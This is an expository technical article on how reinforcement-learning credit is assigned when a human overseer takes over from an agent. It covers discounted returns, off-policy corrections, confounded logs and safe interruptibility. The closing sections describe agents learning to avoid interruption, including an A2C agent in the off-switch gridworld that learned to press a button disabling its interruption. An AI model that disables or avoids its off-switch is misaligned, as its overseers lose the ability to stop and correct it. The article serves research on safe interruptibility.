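# Credit assignment across handoffs between an AI agent and its human controller

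## What credit assignment means when control changes hands

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a long sequence contributed to the result. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961 for machines that learn. A program that wins a game has made many moves, and the win alone does not show which of them helped. The problem changes when a person and an AI agent take turns making the decisions. Suppose a robot gets into trouble during a job, a person takes the controls and resolves it, and the robot then finishes the job successfully. The engineers who train the robot must still decide which of its actions to encourage. If the job had ended in an injury, someone would also have to be held responsible.

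The learner is the agent that engineers are training, and the overseer is the person who watches it and can take over. A handoff is any change of control between them. A takeover passes control from the learner to the overseer, and a handback returns it. The intervention is the period in between, when the overseer acts.

### States, rewards and critics

Much of the research on training comes from robotics and uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and learns from a score called the reward. For example, a robot arm might have to pick up a part and fit it into a housing. The state at each step includes the position of the arm and the part, and anything else that affects what happens next. The learner picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, which in this example is 1 when the part goes in and 0 at every other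 step. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the learner uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one run, from the first grasp to success or failure.

A reward that comes only at the end gives no direct guidance about the first grasp, so training needs a way to carry it backwards. The usual device is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

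G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 now. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

A learner could wait for each episode to end and use the return it actually got. Many methods train a critic as well, a learned estimate of the return to expect from a state or an action. The critic for actions, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then carrying on in some specified way. Engineers often train it by bootstrapping, which means pushing the estimate at one step towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

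Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

A success first raises the estimate for the last action. Later passes raise the estimate for the action before it, and so on back to the start. The policy shifts towards actions that do better than its average in the same state. An action's advantage is the margin by which it beats that average.

Handoffs make the phrase "carrying on in some specified way" ambiguous. In on-policy learning, the critic estimates the value of the policy that chose the actions in the data. Off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy from actions that another policy, or a person, chose. An episode with a takeover mixes the agent's actions with the person's. To separate them, engineers need a control-source label, which records who acted at each step.

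*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats credit as the influence of an action on an outcome. It represents credit as a function of an action, a goal and a context, which can include the policy that acts afterwards. The action value Q is commonly used as a proxy for credit, but it can differ from an action's influence. In one of the survey's examples, the first move alone settles the result, so every later move on the winning path has a high value but no influence. The survey does not address how to decide which of several agents earned a reward, a problem that arises when control passes between an AI agent and a human.

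### A part that jams

An episode of three actions, with γ = 0.9, shows the difficulty. In the starting state s0, the learner makes a sloppy grasp, which jams the part (state s1). The overseer takes over and frees it (state s2). After the handback, the learner inserts the part and earns reward 1. Alone, the learner would have freed the part with probability 0.1 and otherwise failed, with no reward. This is a rescued episode, one that succeeds after a takeover and would probably have failed without it. In this example, insertion from s2 always works, and the overseer steps in at every jam and always clears it.

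Counting back from the reward, the insertion has a return of 1, the overseer's move 0.9, and the sloppy grasp 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A careful grasp would have led straight from s0 to s2 and earned 0.9. The sloppy grasp's observed return is only slightly lower, and only because it took one extra step to reach the reward. With γ = 1, the two grasps would have the same return.

The effect of the 0.81 return on the policy depends on the return the learner expected. Suppose the robot has so far worked without an overseer and has almost always grasped sloppily. Its critic will have settled near 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 for the starting state. A single rescue then yields ten times the expected return, and the update makes the sloppy grasp more likely. Suppose instead that the learner already tries both grasps equally often with the overseer present. The average return is now 0.855, and the sloppy grasp falls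 0.045 short of it, so training discourages that grasp only weakly. Luo, Bai and colleagues describe the same hazard in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), using a grasp that starts to slip before a person completes the lift. They write that crediting the success to the whole episode "can reinforce the very action that required correction".

### Before, during and after the intervention

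The steps before a takeover contain the mistake, if there was one, but usually also competent work. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide a successful episode rescued by a human into normal steps, a suboptimal stretch and the human's steps. They argue that the standard critic update passes "undeserved credit" to the suboptimal stretch. A label recording who was in control at each step shows where the takeover happened, but not where the trouble began. They therefore train a second model on demonstrations to estimate progress through the task. They mark the suboptimal stretch as starting where estimated progress begins to fall, and apply a penalty to the critic's targets there that grows towards the end of the stretch. On five robot tasks, the method reached an average success rate of 82.5%, against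 58.0% for HIL-SERL, an established method that treats all steps alike. The method also pulls the policy directly towards the overseer's corrections, so better credit assignment may not account for the whole gain.

The final outcome is a poor guide to whether a person's correction was good. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the episode fails later on, spreading the failure over every step penalises a correction that may have been good. Engineers also can't assume that corrections are safe to copy. *Q-OIL* (2026), which studies learning from human takeovers, scored actions by how much they delay reaching the goal, with 1 for the best action available. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions 3.16. About 30.1% of intervention segments had a negative progress score, meaning that the robot was, by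 that measure, further from success at the end of the segment than at the start. The gap between demonstrations and takeovers is wide, though the exact figures deserve some caution because they depend on a learned value function.

Even clumsy interventions can help train the critic, because they pass through states that the learner seldom visits. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, includes a task of wiping handwriting off a board. When the data included no human experience, the critic overrated states in which the robot had erased only part of the writing. Adding human experience lowered those values and made the critic's estimates follow real progress more closely. A person's recovery can therefore improve the value estimates for tasks the learner has only partly finished, whether or not the learner should imitate that recovery.

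Fang and colleagues attribute to the current policy only the outcome of the stretch after the last intervention, when the learner is acting again. In the running example, the insertion gets the label "success" and the grasp gets no label. This makes sense as a training signal because the value of an insertion from s2 does not depend on who brought about s2. It would make less sense if the jam had bent the part in a way the sensors missed, since s2 would then leave out something that matters. Overseers may also tend to hand back control once the hard part is over, in which case a high success rate after handback would overstate the learner's ability. *RaC* (2025), a method for teaching robots to recover from errors, avoids the question by ending the episode as soon as the intervention concludes and keeping only the human's steps from such episodes.

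### A number for training and a person who answers

Giving the learner sole credit for a success that the overseer made possible still seems odd, because "credit" has two meanings. In training, credit is a number used to change a policy, and the number is good if later behaviour improves. In ordinary life, credit and blame are about who is responsible for an outcome and must answer for it. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes accountability as actors justifying their decisions and facing consequences for them, and distinguishes this work from research that helps agents learn. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) draws the same distinction.

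Triantafyllou and colleagues study ways to divide a group's shortfall among its members. The shortfall is the gap between the best return the group could expect and the return its actual policies give. One way is to use the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. This method replaces the members' behaviour with the best available behaviour one member at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each member a share of the shortfall equal to the average improvement from replacing its behaviour.

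In the jammed-part example, suppose the learner always grasps sloppily and the overseer can act only after a jam. With an attentive overseer, the shortfall is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and the learner bears all the blame for it, even though the same grasp earned a return of 0.81 in training. If the overseer is asleep, the expected return drops to 0.081 and the shortfall grows to 0.819. The Shapley value assigns about 0.45 of this to the learner and 0.36 to the overseer, so the learner's blame is about five times as large although its behavior is the same. A simpler rule would blame each party for whatever it could have gained by changing its behavior alone. This assigns 0.819 to the learner and 0.729 to the overseer, which together are nearly twice the shortfall. Triantafyllou and colleagues identify this kind of over-blaming as a general defect of the rule.

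Blame scores of this kind can be poor training signals. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that, under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame after switching to a policy that raises the group's return. An agent trained to minimise its blame could therefore learn to avoid that policy.

Credit computed for training is a poor basis for blaming a person. A training signal can be badly wrong in a single episode if its errors cancel over thousands, but a person blamed for one accident gets no such averaging. For this reason, Triantafyllou and colleagues ask that uncertainty about how the agents behave never increase anyone's blame. They name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Unlike a robot, an overseer, an employer or a manufacturer can also pay damages or lose a licence, and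 the legal choice among them depends on more than the return.

*Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea of responsibility to train software agents. In its example, an agent shopping for a user selects the wrong item, checks its stock, and continues using it after the mismatch has become visible. The stock check draws no penalty because the agent could not yet see the error, while the selection and the later failure to correct it share one penalty equally. If the agent then repairs its own error, the reward cannot exceed a fixed fraction of the penalty for making it, so the agent cannot gain by creating errors to repair. Models trained this way ranked first among the compared methods on five of six benchmarks at each of two model sizes. The equal split is a "neutral convention", adopted because one episode cannot reveal how much each decision contributed. Raising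 benchmark scores is reason enough to use such a convention in training, but someone facing a penalty for a particular accident could fairly object to it.

### The learner alone or the learner with its overseer

Even leaving responsibility aside, the training number depends on whether engineers choose to measure the performance of the learner alone or of the learner and its overseer together. Every method for training across handoffs involves this choice, though not always explicitly.

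*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) formalizes this. In the standard model, the action the policy picks is the action that happens. The paper adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually occurs in state s when the learner's policy is π. Among other things, this function can represent an overseer taking over. Bootstrapping then becomes ambiguous, because its target needs a next action a′ and there are two candidates. One comes from the learner's own policy, which the paper calls the virtual policy. The other is the action actually executed, which follows what the paper calls the empirical policy. In the jammed state, the learner's own attempt has a value of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the overseer's has a value of 0.9. The difference carries back to the value of the grasp, discounted by one more step.

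| Value in s0 | Learner alone | Learner with overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful grasp | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sloppy grasp | 0.081 | 0.81 |
| Difference | 0.819 | 0.09 |

Both columns are correct, but under different assumptions about whether the overseer stays. The left column matters if the overseer will be absent once the robot is at work. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car from driving off the road during training but not afterwards, and say that the policy should not learn to rely on such help. If the overseer stays, the right column predicts results accurately. However, it ignores the overseer's effort because the reward includes no penalty for a takeover, so a learner trained on it has little reason to stop jamming parts.

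The left column is harder to fill in. If the overseer steps in at every jam, the log contains no attempts by the learner to free the part. The probability of 0.1 is assumed here, but on a real robot it would have to be estimated or measured by letting the robot fail. A critic that bootstraps on the learner's own next action must then estimate that action's value in s1 from data in which only the overseer acted there. If the critic doesn't distinguish the learner's action from the overseer's, the overseer's 0.9 still propagates back to the grasp. Liu and colleagues argue that the standard update inflates the values of the steps before a takeover, even though it uses the learner's own next action. Importance sampling, the textbook way to evaluate one policy from another's data, reweights each episode by how likely the learner was to have acted the same way. That likelihood is hardest to estimate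 at the steps where the overseer did something the learner would not have done.

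## Off-policy estimates of an episode that a person rescued

Importance sampling estimates an average under one set of probabilities from samples drawn under another. In a rescued episode, the learner and the overseer produced the samples together, while the engineers may want the average return that the learner would get alone. Write π for the learner's policy and μ for the behaviour policy, which is whatever process chose the actions in the log, the person included. The value of taking action a in state s is an average over every way τ in which the episode could continue:

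Q^π(s, a) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) G(τ) = Σ_τ P_μ(τ) × [P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ)] × G(τ)

The second sum is an average over episodes that μ generates, and those are the ones in the log. Each probability P multiplies the chance that the policy picks each action by the chance that the world then responds as it did. The world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so the second kind of factor cancels. What remains is a weight

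w = ∏ π(a_k | s_k) / μ(a_k | s_k),

with one ratio for each step k after the action a.

In the jammed-part episode, suppose the learner's 0.1 is the probability that its policy picks the freeing move, and that the move always works. The overseer picks it with probability 1, so the ratio at that step is 0.1. The learner makes the insertion itself, so the ratio there is 1. Multiplying the sloppy grasp's observed return of 0.81 by these ratios gives 0.081, the grasp's value when the learner works alone.

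Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, refined the method by observing that the weight on a reward should not depend on anything that happens after it. Their per-decision form averages

Σ_k γ^k r_{t+k} × ∏_{i=t+1}^{t+k} π(a_i | s_i) / μ(a_i | s_i)

over the logged episodes. The example has only one reward, at the end, so the answer is again 0.081. Now suppose that the grasp itself also earns 0.2 for lifting the part. Its value for the learner alone becomes 0.281, and the per-decision form gives exactly that. The whole-episode form multiplies the 0.2 by the overseer's ratio too and gives 0.101.

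The two forms should agree on average, but they disagree here because the method requires a "soft" behaviour policy, one that tries every action in every state with some probability, and this overseer never makes the learner's wrong moves. The 0.081 is still correct without those moves only because they earn nothing. If a wrong move broke the part and earned a reward of −1, the grasp would be worth 0.081 − 0.81 = −0.729 to the learner, and both forms would still return 0.081. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which usually steadies the estimate. Here every rescued episode has the same weight, so the weights cancel and the estimate stays at 0.81 however many episodes are logged.

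### Present value and best possible value

An ideal learner would free the part without help, so the best achievable value is 0.9 for the jammed state and 0.81 for the sloppy grasp, the same value the rescue produced. Q-learning is designed to estimate these optimal values, because it bootstraps on the highest-valued next action instead of the one the learner would take. The rescue's estimate for the grasp is therefore correct if the critic is meant to evaluate the best policy, but ten times too high if it is meant to evaluate the learner's current one.

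Engineers deciding whether to leave the robot unattended tonight need the 0.081 estimate. If the learner will keep training until it can clear jams, the estimate should eventually reach 0.81, but using 0.81 before then gives the policy little reason to avoid jams it can't clear. If the learner can never make the freeing move, for example because its gripper can't sense force, 0.81 applies to a policy it can't carry out.

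The optimal value equals the value of the learner plus its overseer only because this overseer is perfect. If the overseer needed two steps to free the part, the grasp would return 0.729 with help but still be worth 0.81 to an ideal learner. Real overseers are more like this slower one. *Q-OIL* compared the person's action with the fully trained policy's action in the same state, across roughly 40,000 intervention steps, and found that the policy's action had at least as high an optimal value. The person's return is therefore better read as a lower bound on what the learner might achieve than as an upper bound.

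### Cutting credit at the edge of an intervention

Some off-policy methods combine reweighting with bootstrapping. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, wrote several such methods in one form. Each step has an error, the amount by which the reward and the next estimate differ from the current estimate:

δ_t = r_t + γ Σ_a π(a | s_{t+1}) Q(s_{t+1}, a) − Q(s_t, a_t)

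The value of the first action then changes by the sum over t of γ^t (c_1 c_2 … c_t) δ_t. The coefficients c, called traces, determine how much a later error δ_t changes the value of an earlier action. The methods differ mainly in how they choose these coefficients, which are all scaled by a parameter λ between 0 and 1.

The table applies five choices to the running example, with λ = 1, both V-trace caps (explained below) at 1, and a critic that starts at zero and moves all the way to each target.

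| Method | Trace c | c at the overseer's step | Sloppy grasp after one rescue | Sloppy grasp in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/μ | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Watkins's Q(λ) | λ if the action is greedy, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.81 or 0 | 0.81 |
| Tree backup | λπ | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Retrace | λ min(1, π/μ) | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| V-trace | min(c̄, π/μ) | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.81 |

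Watkins's Q(λ) (1989) estimates the optimal value. Its trace continues until the first non-greedy action, which is one the critic does not rank highest, regardless of who chose it. While the critic still ranks freeing low, the takeover ends the trace and the grasp gets no credit from the rescue. Once the critic has learned that freeing has a value of 0.9, the trace continues through the intervention.

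Tree backup, which Precup and colleagues introduced, multiplies credit by the learner's action probabilities alone, so it doesn't require knowing how the overseer chooses. But it also shrinks credit across the learner's own steps. If the learner picks each of its actions with probability 0.5, three of them cut the credit to an eighth, even though nobody intervened. Retrace, which Munos and colleagues proposed, leaves the trace whole on those steps, because the importance ratio there is 1, and cuts it where the overseer does something the learner seldom would. This is close to ideal for an episode with a clear handoff, but it requires the overseer's action probabilities. The advantage disappears when the target policy is greedy, because Retrace and tree backup are then identical, as *TBQ(σ)* (2019) points out.

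V-trace comes from *IMPALA* (2018), a system that trains one learner on experience from many machines. It estimates the values of states and caps the ratio twice:

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ_t γ^{t−s} (c_s … c_{t−1}) ρ_t [r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t)]

Here x_t is the state at step t, c_i = min(c̄, π/μ) and ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π/μ). The cap c̄ affects only how fast the estimate converges, while ρ̄ affects its limit, which is the value of a policy that picks each action in proportion to min(ρ̄μ, π). In the jammed state, min(ρ̄μ, π) is 0.1 for freeing and 0 for every move the overseer never makes, so rescaling it to sum to 1 puts all the probability on freeing. The estimated value therefore converges to 0.9 for the jammed state and 0.81 for the grasp. Each update is a tenth of its full size, but the updates continue until the estimate reaches the overseer's value.

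Letting the learner fail now and then helps, though a low cap undoes part of the benefit. Suppose that one jam in ten ends in the learner's wrong move. With ρ̄ = 1, the two minimums are both 0.1, and the value of the jammed state settles at 0.45 and that of the grasp at 0.405. The grasp's value falls to 0.081 only when ρ̄ is raised to 9. *IMPALA* tried caps of 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1 worked best, but its behaviour policies were slightly older copies of the learner, so π and μ differed little. The difference is larger when a person steps in because the learner is about to fail.

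### How a rescue leaks backwards

A critic trained on observed returns without ratios learns the value 0.81. Using returns that cover only a few steps helps little. An uncorrected two-step return for the grasp adds the rewards for the grasp and the overseer's move, then bootstraps from the freed state, where the learner's estimate is 1. This also gives 0.81, even though the bootstrap uses the learner's policy.

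In *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021) analysed a method that averages uncorrected returns of every length. With a fixed behaviour policy μ, the method converges to the value of a mixture policy that follows μ with weight λ. In the example, with λ = 0.5 and the learner's policy also fixed, the mixture frees the part with probability 0.55 and the grasp is worth about 0.45. They found that the method often beat the cautious ones on simulated continuous-control tasks. They also proved that it reaches the optimum if the behaviour policy slowly follows the improving learner, but there is no reason to expect an overseer's habits to change in this way.

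Another way to avoid the bias is to value a whole sequence of actions as a single choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) shows that an n-step return is unbiased for such a sequence but does not converge to the correct value for single actions. If the sequence spans a takeover, the return of 0.81 would be the value of "grasp sloppily, then free the part". That value is accurate, but the learner alone would complete the sequence only one time in ten, so it is little help in judging the grasp by itself.

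In principle, one-step bootstrapping on the learner's own next action avoids this leak, but the log holds no examples of the learner's wrong moves in the jammed state. A table would keep its initial values for those moves. If they start at 0.5, the jammed state is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54 and the grasp is worth 0.486. A neural network generalises from the nearest actions in the data, which are the overseer's successes, and can raise the grasp's value back to 0.81. Sarsa bootstraps on the next action in the log, so it reaches 0.81 without generalising unless engineers modify it. Some robot methods stop bootstrapping at the takeover.

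*ROVE* uses the reward to stop a recovery from making the failed steps before it look successful. It splits an intervention into an adaptation stage, in which the operator is still lining up with the robot's pose, and a recovery stage. Each ordinary step gets a reward of −1, and during fine-tuning on a task, the end of the adaptation stage gets −500, the same penalty as a failed episode. The critic is still optimistic within the data, because its loss puts more weight on outcomes that beat the current estimate, which moves the values towards the best recorded recovery. On a held-out attempt at erasing a whiteboard, a critic trained on average returns gave noisy values, while the optimistic one rated the failed stretch as worse than average.

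### Probabilities that nobody recorded

Importance sampling, Retrace and V-trace all divide by μ, but a person's action probabilities are not known. Munos and colleagues suggest estimating them from the log, which can improve the result but can also bias it. If a model of the overseer put the probability of freeing at 0.5 instead of 1, the ratio would double and the estimate for the grasp would be 0.162.

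When labels record who controlled each step, a common shortcut is to use a ratio of 1 wherever the learner acted and model the person only on the remaining steps. This is sound if the decision to take over depends only on the state, but it fails if the overseer can see what the learner is about to do. Suppose the learner picks a good and a bad move equally often, and the overseer replaces every bad move with the good one. If the good move earns 1 and the bad move earns 0, the learner alone would average 0.5. The shortcut gives the learner's own good moves a weight of 1 and the overseer's a weight of 0.5, so it estimates 0.75. The correct ratio divides the learner's probability of choosing the good move, 0.5, by the probability that either of them makes it, 1, which gives the right estimate of 0.5.

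Robot actions are usually continuous, so the ratio compares probability densities. Retrace still works with densities, but tree backup does not. If both policies are normal distributions of the same width and the overseer's command is three standard deviations from the learner's, the ratio is about 0.011. With seven joints, a difference of one standard deviation in each reduces it to 0.03. More training may not remove this difference. *Q-OIL* found a systematic mismatch between people's corrections and the learner's final behavior, partly because an overseer who can't see the whole policy may correct towards a different strategy, such as grasping from the other side.

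Small differences also accumulate. A two-second intervention at ten commands a second has twenty steps. If the ratio at each step is 0.8, the final weight is about 0.012, so almost no credit passes through the intervention. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) notes that Retrace's product can only shrink, and in practice often shrinks too fast. Uncapped ratios can instead make the variance of the estimate grow without limit. Munos and colleagues show that, for independent ratios, this variance stays finite over long episodes only if the variance of a single ratio is below 1/γ², which is 1.23 at γ = 0.9. In one test by Precup and colleagues, the target policy picked the first of two actions 80% of the time and the behaviour policy picked it 20% of the time. The ratios are then 4 and 0.25, and their variance is 2.25, which would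 be too high at γ = 0.9.

### What the overseer knew and the log did not record

More data and better models of the overseer can shrink the errors above, but they don't help when the overseer acts on something that was never logged. Suppose that half of all jams are loose and half are tight, and that the overseer can hear which is which. Wiggling frees a loose part, and only backing out frees a tight one. The overseer always chooses correctly, so every wiggle in the log succeeds. A learner that can't hear always wiggles. The log shows wiggling in half of the jams, so the ratio is 2 and the jammed state's value is estimated at 0.9. Its true value is 0.45. If an episode contained five such jams, the learner's estimated chance of clearing them all would be 100%, but its actual chance would be about 3%.

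This is confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Sequential ignorability, the assumption that rules it out, requires that the choice of action, given the recorded history, be independent of what would have followed each possible action. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue that human decisions almost always violate this assumption, and show that even slight confounding at every decision can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the same growth to bootstrapping, which passes a biased estimate on to every earlier step.

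The decision to take over can be confounded even if the actions during the takeover are not. Suppose one jam in ten is easy, the learner can clear only the easy ones, and the overseer recognises these and takes over on all the others. In the log, the learner clears every jam it attempts, so an engineer would estimate its success rate at 1 instead of 0.1.

In an Atari experiment in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a skilled agent could see the opponent's position, but the learner could not. The skilled agent used this information to choose its centre shots, so those shots looked more effective in the data than they were. A standard Q-learning agent learned worse with the skilled agent's demonstrations than without them.

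Without further assumptions, no estimator can recover the true value from such a log, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also notes for single decisions. One response is to assume a limit on how much the hidden information influences the overseer and compute a range of possible values, as *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does for tasks without a fixed end. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the estimate can be trusted if the range is narrow, but a wide range means that more data is needed to resolve the confounding. Namkoong and colleagues get useful ranges by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision. Their medical example is the first choice of antibiotics for a patient with suspected sepsis, after which the staff follow a protocol.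 The assumption fits an intervention in which the person uses private information to decide when to step in and then follows a routine, but not one in which they listen to the part throughout.

Recording what the overseer perceives is the more direct remedy. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) shows that when the training log contains more information than the deployed policy will see, reweighting with the full log recovers that policy's value. If the log includes the sound of each jam, the ratio for wiggling a loose part drops from 2 to 1, and the estimate for the jammed state is the correct 0.45. If the information can't be recorded, the agent can still infer some of it from the person's choice. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent earned more the more it took a human's intended action into account, and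 concludes that the person should stay involved even after training, for as long as they know something the agent does not.

### Steps without a gradient

Policy-gradient methods skip the question of what each action is worth in general and adjust the policy directly. They raise the log-probability of each action taken in proportion to its advantage A_t:

Σ_t A_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, worked out what a takeover does to this sum. Let g(s) be the probability that the overseer acts in state s, and π_h the overseer's policy. The actions then come from the mixture g(s)π_h + (1 − g(s))π. The learner's parameters do not affect π_h, so the gradient of the mixture's log-probability is

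(1 − g(s)) ∇π(a | s) / [g(s)π_h(a | s) + (1 − g(s))π(a | s)]

If the overseer always acts in a state, g(s) = 1 and the gradient there is zero, because the sum includes only the learner's own steps. In the running example, the overseer could clear a thousand jams and the learner would still free the part with probability 0.1. The grasp still gets credit for the rescue, however, because the advantages include rewards earned through the intervention. Wang and colleagues offset this with a penalty for each step the overseer controls. In the example, a penalty of 0.81 would lower the grasp's value to 0.081.

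Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone flying between obstacles, with a program as the overseer. The version with only the masked gradient did acceptably while the overseer was present. Without the overseer, it collided in 42% of test runs, against 22.5% for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that had been allowed to crash during training. It had learned to avoid dangerous situations but not to recover from them. They then added an imitation loss, which penalized the squared distance between the learner's action and the overseer's on every step the overseer controlled, and the collision rate fell to 0%.

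That result is partly due to the overseer, which planned its routes from an exact map. The drone never had the map, but its depth camera and short memory evidently supplied enough of the same information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers the harder case, in which the imitator never gets the expert's extra information. A learner that can't hear the jam and minimises squared distance would output a command halfway between wiggling and backing out, which may free neither kind of jam. Human clumsiness is also a problem. After *ROVE*'s developers trained a humanoid robot to imitate its operators' interventions, it did worse on both tasks than before and often moved hesitantly.

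A critic lets the policy learn from the overseer's steps without copying them all. It can record that freeing the part is worth 0.9, and the policy can then shift towards that move. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) chose a critic-based method for this reason in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, with a language model as the supervisor. Their convergence proof is for a critic that bootstraps on the mixture of learner and supervisor, and such a critic would value the sloppy grasp at 0.81. But the training loss they give bootstraps on the learner's own actions, so its target for the grasp is 0.081. That target depends on estimates for moves that the supervisor may never have let the learner make.

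## Learners that ignore interruptions and learners that model the person

One approach trains the learner as though takeovers never happened, which keeps the overseer's skill from affecting the learner's value estimates. It grew out of a safety concern that a learner might find out how to avoid being switched off. The opposite approach feeds the person's commands into the learner and trains the two as a team.

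*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the concern with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot therefore gets the outdoor reward only half the time, which gives it more incentive to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes carried in. Deleting the interrupted episodes is likely to introduce another bias. For instance, if the person steps in only when the robot is about to fail, the remaining episodes are all successes.

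### A definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own policy instead of an event in the world. An interruption scheme has three parts. The function I gives the probability, after the history h so far, that the situation calls for an interruption. The policy π_INT chooses the actions while the interruption lasts. The number θ_t, between 0 and 1, limits how often interruptions take effect at time t. The actions then come from the mixture

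θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h),

where π is the base policy, the one the learner follows when nobody interrupts.

θ_t is the probability that pressing the stop button works, which is separate from how often anyone presses it. Early in training, some presses therefore do nothing. The definition requires θ_t to rise to 1, so that the button becomes fully reliable in the limit.

The test uses the histories that the interrupted learner produces. At each point, it compares the return of the best possible policy with that of the learner's base policy, calculating both as if no further interruption would occur. The learner is safely interruptible if the gap between these returns shrinks to zero for every choice of I and π_INT, given some suitable schedule for θ_t. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. A learner that passes ends up acting as though nobody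 will interrupt it again, so it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

This is achievable in small, finite problems if exploration meets two conditions. The base policy must gradually stop exploring and settle on the actions it values most, and the interrupted learner must still try every action in every state infinitely often. One working schedule sets both the chance of a random action and the chance that an interruption fails to 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. An uninterrupted random action then has probability 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit.

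In the jammed-part example, this schedule would add the attempts that are missing from the log when the overseer is perfectly reliable, but very slowly. Over 10,000 jams, the intervention would fail to take effect about 199 times, and only about ten of those failures would lead to a random move. The schedule is also hard to justify where a failed intervention causes a collision instead of a dropped part.

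### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning bootstraps on the highest-valued next action, so interruptions change how often the learner visits each state but not the values it converges to. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under the exploration conditions.

Sarsa bootstraps on the next action actually taken, so its values include the effect of future interruptions. The counterexample in the proof has a discount factor of 0.5 and two routes. The first gives a reward of 1 per step, for a return of 2, but passes through a state where an interruption cuts the reward to 0. The second gives 0.9 per step, for a return of 1.8, and avoids that state. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first route's value drops to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa converges to the second.

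The fix, called Safe Sarsa, changes only the update. When someone else acts, the learner draws a next action from its own base policy and bootstraps from that action's value, even though the action was never taken.

In the running example, suppose the intervention takes effect in 90% of jams and the learner's policy stays the same. Plain Sarsa values the jammed state at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.819 and the sloppy grasp at about 0.74. As the intervention becomes fully reliable, the grasp's value rises towards 0.81. Safe Sarsa values the grasp at 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 however often the overseer steps in, provided the learner has tried enough wrong moves to learn that they earn no reward.

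The difference can change which action the learner chooses. If the careful grasp took two extra steps, it would be worth 0.729. Plain Sarsa with a reliable overseer would then choose the sloppy grasp and wait for the rescue, while Safe Sarsa would still choose the careful grasp.

Safe Sarsa's estimate follows the learner's current policy, so it rises to the optimal 0.81 as the learner comes to free the part every time. Q-learning's estimate moves toward 0.81 from the start. Both are safely interruptible because the definition concerns only what learning converges to, even if the values before then don't reflect what the learner can currently do. The theorems also assume that the learner and the overseer choose from the same set of actions, so they don't cover a gripper that can never make the freeing move.

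### The off-switch test of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment with neural networks. In its off-switch environment, a small grid, the agent must pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point with each step. One corridor cell has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends, which brings its total to about −100. The agent can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, but this makes its path longer. A hidden performance score counts only the uninterrupted episodes, so the detour lowers it.

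The experiment compared two agents that were recent at the time. A2C, an on-policy agent that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy agent based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results are better evidence of typical behaviour than of reliability.

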